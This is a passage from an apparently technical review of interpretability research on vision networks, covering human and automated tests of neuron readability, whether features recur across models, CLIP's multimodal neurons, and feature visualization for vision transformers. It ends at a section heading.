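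The number and kind of concept detectors also depended on training. AlexNet had more detectors when trained to recognize places than when trained to recognize ImageNet's objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Versions trained without human labels, such as by solving photo jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small ResNet to produce captions, and it developed many object detectors, which fits the later findings on CLIP. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although the network's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

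### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also showed that two networks can be equally accurate while one is much harder to read. They took the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and replaced them with 256 mixtures, using a random rotation $Q$. If $f(x)$ is the layer's original output and $g$ is the rest of the network, the new versions are

$$r=Q f(x),\qquad g'(r)=g(Q^{\top} r)$$

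The second function reverses the rotation before continuing, so the network gives exactly the same answers as before.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for cats and one for cars, with activations $n_1$ and $n_2$. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each new activation depends on both cats and cars, but together they contain the same information as the original two.

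After the full rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. These results contradict the 2013 claim that random mixtures of neurons are as meaningful as single neurons, at least for concepts in Broden.

To test whether a network needs a step that undoes the rotation, Zhou and colleagues kept AlexNet's convolutional layers fixed, rotated their output and retrained the layers above from scratch. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained it without the rotation. A network can therefore use scrambled neurons almost as well as readable ones. Greater accuracy does not by itself require clearer neurons, so whether neurons become clearer as networks improve depends on architecture and training.

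### Nine models and 130,000 answers

A label from Broden doesn't show that a person can predict what a neuron will do. Zimmermann and colleagues used the forced-choice test to measure this for nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They chose the models to compare several differences in design:

| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
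| Type of building block | ViT-B (a vision transformer), ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) |
| Training data and task | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each with a CLIP-trained counterpart |
| Resistance to deliberately misleading images | ResNet-50 and a version trained to resist them |

For each model, the researchers picked 84 neurons by drawing a layer at random and then a neuron within it. Otherwise the late layers would have dominated the sample, since they usually have the most neurons. Thirty people judged each neuron. The study covered 767 neurons and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Of those responses, 76,000 passed every quality check.

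When people were given dataset examples as the explanation, they were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models' own accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from roughly 60% to 85%. None of the eight newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored somewhat lower. Models whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret. When the explanations were optimized images, scores tended to fall as classification accuracy rose, but the ResNet trained to resist misleading images scored higher than every other model except GoogLeNet.

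This is strong evidence against a large improvement with size, but weaker evidence that interpretability got worse. Most differences between the models were not statistically significant. The researchers chose the number of neurons to detect a gap of ten percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The selection of neurons may also have favoured GoogLeNet. They took its neurons only from module outputs, but they also sampled layers inside the blocks of the other convolutional networks, including normalization layers.

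### Less extreme test images

The 80% score depends on unusual photographs. For each neuron, the researchers ranked ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images by activation. They used the 180 strongest as candidates for the examples and the next 20 as test images. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

The researchers then repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained counterpart with less extreme test images. The examples still came from the ends of the range, but the strongly activating test images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. People did much worse even at the 99th percentile. Their performance fell close to chance with optimized images, which the researchers tested only for the ordinary ResNet-50. The neurons that people found easiest in the original test did not reliably stay readable.

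The change is larger than Zimmermann and colleagues suggest when they call it slight. The original test images came from the top 200 in the ranking, while the 99th percentile is around 12,800th place. Still, an image that activates a neuron more strongly than 99% of the others do is not a weak example, and someone who understood the neuron ought to recognize it.

The researchers considered whether medium activations might mean something different from strong ones, which would make the harder test unfair. They found that activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that medium and strong responses probably reflect the same behaviour. That conclusion doesn't follow for every neuron. CLIP's East Africa neuron, for instance, seems to respond to different things at the two levels. For a neuron like this, the drop in performance would show that the strongest examples reveal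 only part of its behaviour, even if each part is easy to understand.

### A program in place of the participants

Testing people on every neuron would have been far too expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore automated the forced-choice test. Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating test images, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of examples, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between an image and a set. The program estimates the probability of a correct answer as

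$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability rises. The probability $p$ is high when each test image looks more like its own set of examples than like the other set. The neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The scores correlated with the human data at 0.98 across models and at 0.80 across individual neurons, where noise in the human answers limited the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. When 236 new participants took the test, they did best on the neurons rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

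Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and this time its score was not based on a small sample from the ends of its modules. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. The most readable neurons scored about equally well in all models. The averages differed mostly because the less readable models had a larger minority of neurons with scores near 0.5, the level of guessing.

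A correlation between accuracy and readability doesn't show that size affects readability, because better training can make a model more accurate without making it larger, and the 835 models also differed in architecture and training data. Within models, wider layers tended to have more readable neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. But wider layers are often deeper, and deeper layers also tended to be more readable, apart from dips near the beginning and at the end.

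The clearest evidence that neurons become harder to read as a model improves comes from tracking one ResNet-50 through training, with its architecture, size and training images held fixed. Its average interpretability score jumped to around 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined over the rest of the 100 passes while accuracy kept rising. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. This is nearly the reverse of Olah's account, in which concepts go from confused to crisp as models get stronger.

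However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons help explain how the network works. The ResNet scored above chance before any training because many of its randomly initialized neurons responded to colour. A neuron that detects blue is easy to predict but explains little about how the network recognizes a fish. The measure also relies on visual similarity, so it may score CLIP's multimodal neurons too low.

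### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with comparing models by forced choice. A participant can sometimes pick the right photograph because the other one resembles the weakly activating examples. If those examples all show corn and one test image shows corn, the participant can choose the other image without knowing what the neuron detects.

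To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which contain little information about the neuron. If the test measured only whether people recognized the feature, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

In the 2023 study, these two models had scored 83% and 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines and concluded that the order reverses, because the transformer is further above its own baseline. Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, though. The earlier formula for guessing, with the baseline $b$ in place of 50%, gives the share of trials in which people recognize the feature as

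$$k=\frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

where $p$ is their overall accuracy. This gives about 57% for both models. The original difference disappears under this correction, but the order doesn't reverse. Small gaps between models in forced-choice scores therefore mean very little.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a feature's optimized image and nine dataset examples, with heatmaps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features were dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, and all came from the end of each model's image encoder.

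In the table, a location score of 50 corresponds to chance. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Learned from | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
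| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last five models are about the same size, so size can't explain why ViT-B scored higher than the other four. Only the first two rows compare different sizes with the same kind of training, and there the larger model did better on both measures. This is only a hint that size can help, since it comes from one pair of models. ViT-B's dictionary was also twice as large as ViT-S's, which may have separated its features more finely.

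The choice of features probably favoured models trained on labels. Colin and colleagues trained the dictionaries on ImageNet photographs and selected the features that mattered most for classifying such photographs, so they were unlikely to select a CLIP feature for a politician or a written word.

They also conclude that readability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to show this. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the location score was −0.48, which is not statistically significant, but it is close to the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models. Both results may well reflect the same trend.

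Models with features confined to small regions of an image scored higher. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did much better than DINOv2. Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study looked for a similar relationship among individual neurons and found none, so it may hold only between models, or only for dictionary entries. Models also scored higher if their broad groupings of similar things matched people's. This fits Olah's idea that a capable model can become hard to read because its concepts are alien, but it suggests that the way a model learned matters as well as how capable it is.

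Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest location and agreement scores. People's sense that they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for a test of whether they do. This is another reason to be cautious about the optimistic reports on CLIP and the modernized InceptionV1.

### CLIP's late layers

OpenAI's researchers judged 76% of their sample of CLIP neurons interpretable, yet CLIP-trained models had no advantage in the 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues. The results differ partly because OpenAI sampled only the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled throughout the network.

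In both CLIP-trained models, neurons in later layers tended to be easier to interpret. The rank correlation between a layer's position and its interpretability score was 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet and 0.64 for the CLIP transformer. For the same architectures trained on ImageNet, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.26, and neither was statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer and early ones less clear. If so, OpenAI studied the layers where CLIP was easiest to interpret, and an average over all layers would hide the improvement.

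The choice of test images could also have raised or lowered CLIP's score. The 2023 study used ImageNet photographs for every model, although CLIP had learned from a much wider range of images. The ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate the Spider-Man neuron might all show spiders and webs, so a participant could score perfectly by looking for spiders without learning that the neuron also responds to the superhero. For a neuron that responds to a region or a religion, the top ImageNet photographs might have no visible theme, and the neuron would seem unreadable. OpenAI's researchers used a broader set of images and also tested written words, so they could notice connections that ImageNet photographs would not have shown.

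The standards differed as well, since OpenAI's experts only had to name a neuron, while the participants in 2023 had to predict its response.

### How to isolate the effect of size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train one architecture at several widths on the same images and task, and repeat each run from different random starts. They could vary depth in a separate series. Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 come closest to this. A forced-choice comparison of them would need neurons from corresponding layers and a separate baseline for each network, to account for participants guessing by elimination.

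Larger networks are usually more accurate, so even this experiment would mix the effects of size and accuracy. Researchers could separate them using copies saved during training. They could compare a fully trained small network with a large one saved when it reached the same accuracy, then follow the large one as it improves. If extra neurons reduce superposition, the large network's neurons should be easier to interpret at equal accuracy. If better performance requires features that people find harder to recognize, its neurons should become harder to interpret as training continues. Both could be true, in which case the effect of scaling up would depend on which was stronger.

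The experiment would need many more neurons than earlier ones. The sample of 84 per model was meant to detect a gap of ten percentage points. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting three points would take roughly 900 neurons per model. The automated score could easily cover that many, with people checking a random subset. Reporting both the share of neurons that people can predict and the number of different concepts those neurons cover would also be useful, because a larger network could easily have a smaller share of predictable neurons that cover more concepts.

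A second series could keep the network's size fixed and vary the number of training images. A third could train the same network on the same images, once with labels and once with captions.

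## Which findings recurred in larger and different networks

Larger networks would be easier to interpret if researchers could recognize many of their neurons from networks they had already studied. Olah and colleagues hoped this would be possible. The third claim of *Zoom In*, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the claim is true in a strong form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and consult it for every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models, study each from scratch, and hope that these models "stop changing every year".

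Findings and methods can hold up differently in new networks. Curve detectors might appear in every new network even if nobody could make readable pictures of them any more. An optimizer might also keep producing readable pictures, but of entirely new features.

### Four copies of AlexNet

Five years before *Zoom In*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues ran what should have been the easiest test of universality in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, varying only the random initialization. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly.

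The researchers then compared every neuron $i$ in one network with every neuron $j$ in the same layer of another. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the two activations, with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ over the validation images, their correlation is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Two neurons that always rise and fall together have a correlation of 1. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had none.

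| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because at that level one neuron accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

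A neuron with no counterpart in another network may still detect something that the other network represents. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might cover the variety of human faces with six neurons and another with five. If a neuron is an equal mixture of four uncorrelated neurons in the other network, it correlates with each at 0.5, although the four together predict it perfectly. The curve detectors could easily behave like this, because two networks may both cover all orientations with neurons centred on different angles.

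To test for such mixtures, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers did not know whether these layers really differed between the two networks or whether the map had failed to train properly.

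### Curve and high-low frequency detectors

The best-known examples of universality come from the early layers, where Li and colleagues found the closest matches. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the networks systematically.

High-low frequency detectors are a better test because nobody had expected them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen in InceptionV1's mixed3a and shows similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Each network has a family of these detectors that covers every direction, though the exact orientations differ. A version of AlexNet trained to recognize places also has likely candidates.

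The human reviewers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* looked at features from all layers of an ordinary vision transformer, a CLIP transformer and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They too found edges, curves and smooth textures, so these features recurred despite changes in architecture and training task.

### When similar responses come from different features

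Two neurons can have similar feature visualizations or correlated activations without detecting the same thing. Olah and colleagues raised this objection themselves, with the example of a fur detector in one network and a dog detector in another. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show dogs and 5 more show other furry things. If the fur detector fires for all 25 and the dog detector fires only for the 20 dog photographs, their correlation is 0.87, a very good match by Li and colleagues' standard.

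The weights give stronger evidence. For the high-low frequency detectors, the OpenAI group approximated the weight from each earlier neuron $c$ to each detector $k$ at position $(i,j)$ with two components:

$$W_k(c,i,j)\approx C_1(c)\,S_{k,1}(i,j)+C_2(c)\,S_{k,2}(i,j)$$

The non-negative numbers $C_1(c)$ and $C_2(c)$ give each earlier neuron's share in the two components. The grids $S_{k,1}$ and $S_{k,2}$ show where each component excites or inhibits the detector. In InceptionV1, one component responded to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, and the detectors combined them with opposite signs on opposite sides. The group found the same arrangement in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet.

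This procedure always returns two components, but it doesn't force one to represent fine detail and the other smoothness. The result is therefore good evidence that the networks compute the feature in the same way. The evidence is somewhat weaker for networks other than InceptionV1, because the group identified their components only from optimized images, whereas in InceptionV1 it had also measured responses to artificial waves of many frequencies.

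Sometimes networks reach a similar result by different means. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, then merges them into neurons that respond to both. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for a similar merging of small and large versions of a feature in an 18-layer ResNet. Each ResNet block computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, so a neuron in the sum could respond to a small spotted texture through the input and to a larger one through the correction.

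For each neuron, Longon made optimized images for the block's input, for the correction the block adds, and for their sum. A neuron passed if enlarging the input's image raised the correction's response, and if the sum's responses to the input's and correction's images were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In two of the blocks, 23 and 46 neurons passed, about 18% of each block. Replacing their activations with averages hurt recognition of enlarged images slightly more than expected from its effect on ordinary images.

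The effect was small, and Longon calls the findings tentative. The selection also depends on optimized images and would need to be repeated with photographs. If the result holds, ResNet18 merges separate detectors as InceptionV1 does, but it adds them through shortcuts, which InceptionV1 lacks.

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compared computation in pairs of large vision models. They trained a shared dictionary of features across several layers of both models, then looked for the circuit of features each model needs to recognize a class such as "rabbit". A few hundred features that both models needed preserved 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy. Hundreds of other shared features mattered to only one model. Two networks can therefore represent the same thing but differ in whether they use it, which comparing pictures of their features would not reveal.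 Training one dictionary on both models may favour features that fit both, so the overlap could depend partly on the method.

### Neurons shared by classifiers and generators

The copies of AlexNet had the same design and task. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight models with much less in common. Five analyse images: a ResNet-50 trained on labels, a CLIP ResNet-50, and three models trained on images alone. The other three generate images from random numbers.

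The matching works in four steps:

1. A generator draws 1,600 images, and each of the other models processes them.
2. For every pair of neurons, one from the generator and one from another model, the program correlates their activations over all images and positions. It compares all layers with one another, because the same feature may appear at different depths.
3. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches.
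4. It keeps the generator neurons that have a partner in every other model under comparison, and groups near-duplicates into concepts.

About 50 concepts typically remained for a given set of images. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photos, these concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours and shading.

A generator also offers a new way to make feature visualizations. The researchers searched for inputs that made it generate images matching a neuron's activity. These images showed that one neuron responded to the colour red, although it had seemed to respond to a hat. They could also edit images through the shared neurons, for example by lowering one neuron's activation until the beer disappeared from a glass.

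Fifty concepts are few compared with the thousands of neurons in each model, and the procedure can only find what the generator draws. A generator of cats or ImageNet objects would reveal little about whether CLIP shares its Spider-Man neuron or its region neurons with other models. The matches can also be misleading. In a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" neurons of two models both fired where the tongue would have been, so what they share is evidently not simply the detection of tongues.

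### A growing number but a shrinking share

Some of the same researchers later asked how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched vision transformers with image generators of similar size, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 50,000 images and required each neuron to be the other's single best match. The number of shared neurons $R$ grew with the total number of neurons $N$ as

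$$R=c\,N^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the network falls by 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend, which rules out the explanation that larger networks simply offer more chances for accidental matches.

The researchers also showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 most activating images for samples of neurons and asked whether each neuron responded to one coherent thing. As the vision models grew, the answer was "yes" more often for shared neurons and less often for the others. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted with 79% accuracy which new images would activate a neuron (chance was 50%). As in the forced-choice test, the activating images in this check came from the top of the neuron's activation range.

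This split fits Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that a minority of hard-to-interpret neurons lowered some models' averages. An average hides the difference if one group of neurons becomes clearer and the other more confusing.

Dravid and colleagues explain the growth law with a model of superposition. It ranks features by importance, $w_r\propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, and lets $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature $r$. Training is supposed to maximize

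$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant and

$$s_r=\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta}-1$$

for features more important than a cutoff rank $r_0$. All others get zero. Adding up the $s_r$ shows that the budget $\kappa N$ has to grow like $r_0^{\beta}$, so the number of cleanly isolated features grows only like $N^{1/\beta}$. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta\approx1.7$.

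The good fit does not prove superposition, because the model assumes superposition. Cammarata could reply that larger networks use their extra neurons for rarer things, and that two networks trained on different images have fewer of those in common. Cammarata would find it harder to explain why the other neurons seemed less coherent in larger models, although a judge who sees only 20 images might miss how a neuron's responses are related.

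DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did not follow the law, as its number of shared neurons did not rise steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that its training is the cause, because it pushes intermediate activations to keep statistics from an earlier stage. Yet in Colin and colleagues' experiment, people located DINOv3's features much more accurately than DINOv2's. That experiment used dictionary entries rather than neurons, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can be fairly readable without following the law.

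### Concept neurons after CLIP

CLIP's multimodal neurons were first found in a convolutional network, but most later CLIP models are transformers. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found similarly abstract neurons in a CLIP transformer, including one for music and one for death. Others seemed to correspond to prepositions or adjectives. Vision transformers trained without captions had neurons for physical objects and shapes instead, which fits the original study's explanation that abstract neurons come from learning with captions. The published examples for the death neuron are optimized images and ImageNet photographs. They show that it responds to an abstract theme, but not whether it also responds to the written word.

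Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues found a different kind of multimodal neuron in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text (*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, 2023). Other researchers had connected GPT-J to an image encoder trained only on images, using a single linear layer trained to produce captions. The combined model could describe photographs, but it was unclear where visual information turned into words.

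It apparently did not happen in the connecting layer. When Schwettmann and colleagues translated that layer's outputs into the nearest words, the words fitted the image no better than random ones did. They then looked for neurons inside GPT-J that contributed to a noun in the caption, scoring each neuron by

$$g=Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z}$$

where $Z$ is the neuron's activation for a patch of the image and $y$ is the score of the noun. To see what a neuron contributes, they converted its outgoing weights into the words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in images and promoted "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

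Switching off up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons from the same layers had hardly any effect. GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons of this type, so 6,400 is 1.4% of them. The comparison is slightly biased toward finding an effect, because the researchers selected the neurons for their influence on that noun. A stricter control would switch off the neurons for "horse" and check whether captions about dogs stay the same.

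These neurons only partly resemble those in CLIP. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron recognizes a concept, while the horse neuron turns visual information into a word. Schwettmann and colleagues also found their neurons in a different way, inferring each one's meaning from its effect on the text, without an optimized image.

### Typographic attacks and defences

The typographic attacks also work on models newer than the one on which OpenAI demonstrated them. *SCAM* confirmed this with photographs of objects that carried handwritten labels. Chatbots that process images can have the same weakness, because many of them use a CLIP-style encoder.

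Defences now target specific parts of the network. *Dyslexify* switches off the attention heads that carry information about written text to CLIP's final output, and it needs no retraining. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between image patches. The original CLIP study lacked this kind of practical result. However, a model that ignores writing also loses useful information from signs and labels.

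### Why the standard pictures failed on transformers

When Ghiasi and colleagues applied activation maximization to vision transformers, the pictures for many parts of the network were mostly fine noise and looked much the same for early and late layers.

Ghiasi and colleagues had started with the parts that have no counterpart in a convolutional network. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, 768 in their main model. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value is passed to the first. The researchers suggest that each of the 768 numbers mixes several concepts because the list has to represent so many.

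There is also a mathematical reason not to expect meaning in a single number from a query or key. The network uses queries $q$ and keys $k$ only through their product. One could therefore apply the same rotation $R$ to both,

$$(Rq)^{\top}(Rk)=q^{\top}k$$

and the network would behave exactly as before, although every individual number had changed. Bau and colleagues had to add a step to undo their rotation of AlexNet's neurons. Here the rotation cancels by itself, so training has little reason to line up concepts with single numbers.

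Each transformer layer also has a feed-forward part, which expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function similar to rectification to each one separately, and compresses the result again. Because the function acts on each number separately, a rotation would change the network's behaviour, and individual numbers are more likely to mean something. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the pictures became readable when they used these 3,072 neurons. For neuron $i$, they maximized its summed activation $A_{p,i}$ over all patches $p$, averaged over several randomly altered copies of the image:

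$$\sum_{p}A_{p,i}(x)-\lambda\,TV(x)$$

Here $TV(x)$ measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty on noise. The alterations shifted the image, changed its colours and added random noise. The method worked on 38 transformer models. As in convolutional networks, the pictures progressed from edges and textures to parts and whole objects.

The researchers also checked where in an image the neurons were active. A neuron whose visualization looked like gravel fired on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard standing on it. This is more surprising than in a convolutional network, because every patch in a transformer can receive information from the whole image. Neurons in the last layer are not localized in this way, because that layer spreads the same information over all patches. A classifier that normally uses one special summary position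 was right for 84.2% of images, and it was still right for 75.8% on average when the researchers gave it a single ordinary patch instead. A map of where a last-layer neuron fires is therefore of little use for locating the object.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

The remedy for noise in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* is stricter than the scaled waves of the 2017 recipe. It writes the image as

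$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves, $r$ holds their strengths, fixed at values typical of photographs, and $\varphi$ holds their phases.

Fine noise can no longer build up, but the optimizer can still change the picture a lot by shifting the waves against each other. For example, one wave might have three times the frequency and a third of the strength of another. If both start rising from zero at the same point, they add up to a broad bar with steep sides. If their crests coincide, they form a narrow peak. The disadvantage is that every picture must contain a typical amount of fine detail, even for a neuron that responds to a clear, empty sky.

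*Sparks of Explainability* presents this as the first method to visualize features in large modern networks without a learned image generator. That claim seems too strong, because Ghiasi and colleagues had already published pictures for 38 transformers, although their method relied on more hand-chosen alterations. Differences between networks remained even with better pictures. In the human experiments that accompanied the new method, people found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet-50 or VGG16.

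### Describing CLIP in words

For CLIP, there is an alternative that needs no pictures. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used the fact that a transformer's output is a running total. CLIP's final image vector is therefore a sum of contributions, most importantly from attention heads in the last few layers:

$$I=\sum_{l,h,p}c_{l,h,p}+\text{other terms}$$

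$c_{l,h,p}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from patch $p$. CLIP compares image vectors directly with caption vectors, so one can compare each contribution with captions too. For each head, the researchers collected its contributions for many images and searched a large pool of descriptions for the one whose direction explained the most variation. They then removed that direction and repeated the search.

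Some heads specialized in colours, numbers of objects or places. Removing heads that tracked the background made CLIP less likely to misclassify a water bird because it stood in front of a forest. The method describes what a whole head adds to the output, so it is easier to apply than examining thousands of neurons. But it can only choose descriptions from the pool, and it does not explain how earlier layers produce what the heads pass on. It also depends on captions, so it does not work directly on a model such as DINOv3, which was not trained on language.

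### Pictures from DINOv3

Optimized images are still useful for such models. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) made them for the small version of DINOv3, which summarizes an image in 384 numbers. Jensen trained a sparse autoencoder on these summaries, obtained about 12,000 directions, and used an optimizer to search for an image whose summary pointed in each direction. Combining the directions for corn kernels and triumphal arches produced an image of an arch made of corn.

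During the search, the optimizer cropped and altered the image in the same way as DINOv3's training does. This uses the idea of transformation robustness from 2017, but takes the alterations from the model's training rather than from the researcher's judgement of which changes should not matter.

Jensen also applied the method to the model's summary of a real photograph of a mountain lake, so that the resulting image could be compared with the original. This check would have been useful in earlier work. The new image contained mountains, snow and a lake, but its colours and contrast were stronger, and some objects were duplicated or in the wrong place. A reader who knows this will not conclude that a feature stands for vivid colours or repeated objects. However, the directions come from the model's final summary, so the pictures reveal little about how its layers compute that summary. The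 post also reports no test of whether people can predict anything from the pictures.

| Finding or method | First studied in | Retested in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | InceptionV1 | AlexNet, VGG19, a ResNet, vision transformers | Recurred |
| High-low frequency detectors | InceptionV1 | AlexNet, InceptionV3 and V4, a ResNet | Recurred, with similar weights in three networks |
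| One-to-one matches between neurons | Copies of AlexNet | Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters | More matches in larger models but a smaller share; no clear trend in DINOv3 |
| Merging separate detectors | InceptionV1 | ResNet18 | Tentative evidence, with different wiring |
| Neurons for abstract concepts | CLIP RN50x4 | A CLIP transformer | Recurred; response to written words not shown |
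| Multimodal neurons | CLIP RN50x4 | GPT-J with an image encoder | Related neurons that turn images into words |
| Typographic attacks | CLIP RN50x4 | Newer image-and-text models | Still effective; targeted defences reduce them |
| Optimized images of neurons | Small networks, then InceptionV1 | 38 vision transformers | Readable for feed-forward neurons but not for queries, keys and values |
| Optimized images of dictionary directions | InceptionV1 | DINOv3, small version | Often recognizable, but untested with people |
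| Text descriptions of components | CLIP RN50x4, single neurons | CLIP transformers, attention heads | Worked for some heads; requires a model trained with captions |

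## How much of each network was explained, and at what cost

The curve detectors recurred in several other networks, but they make up only ten of InceptionV1's several thousand neurons. Most of AlexNet, InceptionV1 and CLIP remains unexplained. Researchers have pictures of far more neurons in these networks than they have studied closely, and they have tested explanations for very few.

### A picture for every neuron

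In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in a set of well-known vision models. According to InfoQ (2020), it contained feature visualizations, dataset examples, and plots of how neurons respond to families of synthetic images. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported that the first nine models included AlexNet and InceptionV1, and that the collection held millions of images. OpenAI added CLIP in 2021.

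Anyone with the Lucid library could already make such pictures, but OpenAI pointed out that visualizing a whole network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. With Microscope, looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes. Each neuron also had its own web address, so people could check each other's claims. OpenAI gave the example of a claim that neuron 447 in mixed4c detects cars using input from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous module.

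By this measure, the method kept up almost perfectly, because making the pictures takes only computing time and a wider network just needs more of it. But a person still has to look at each picture to learn anything from it, and the experiments with human participants showed that even then the picture may not be enough to predict what the neuron does.

### Counting the explained neurons

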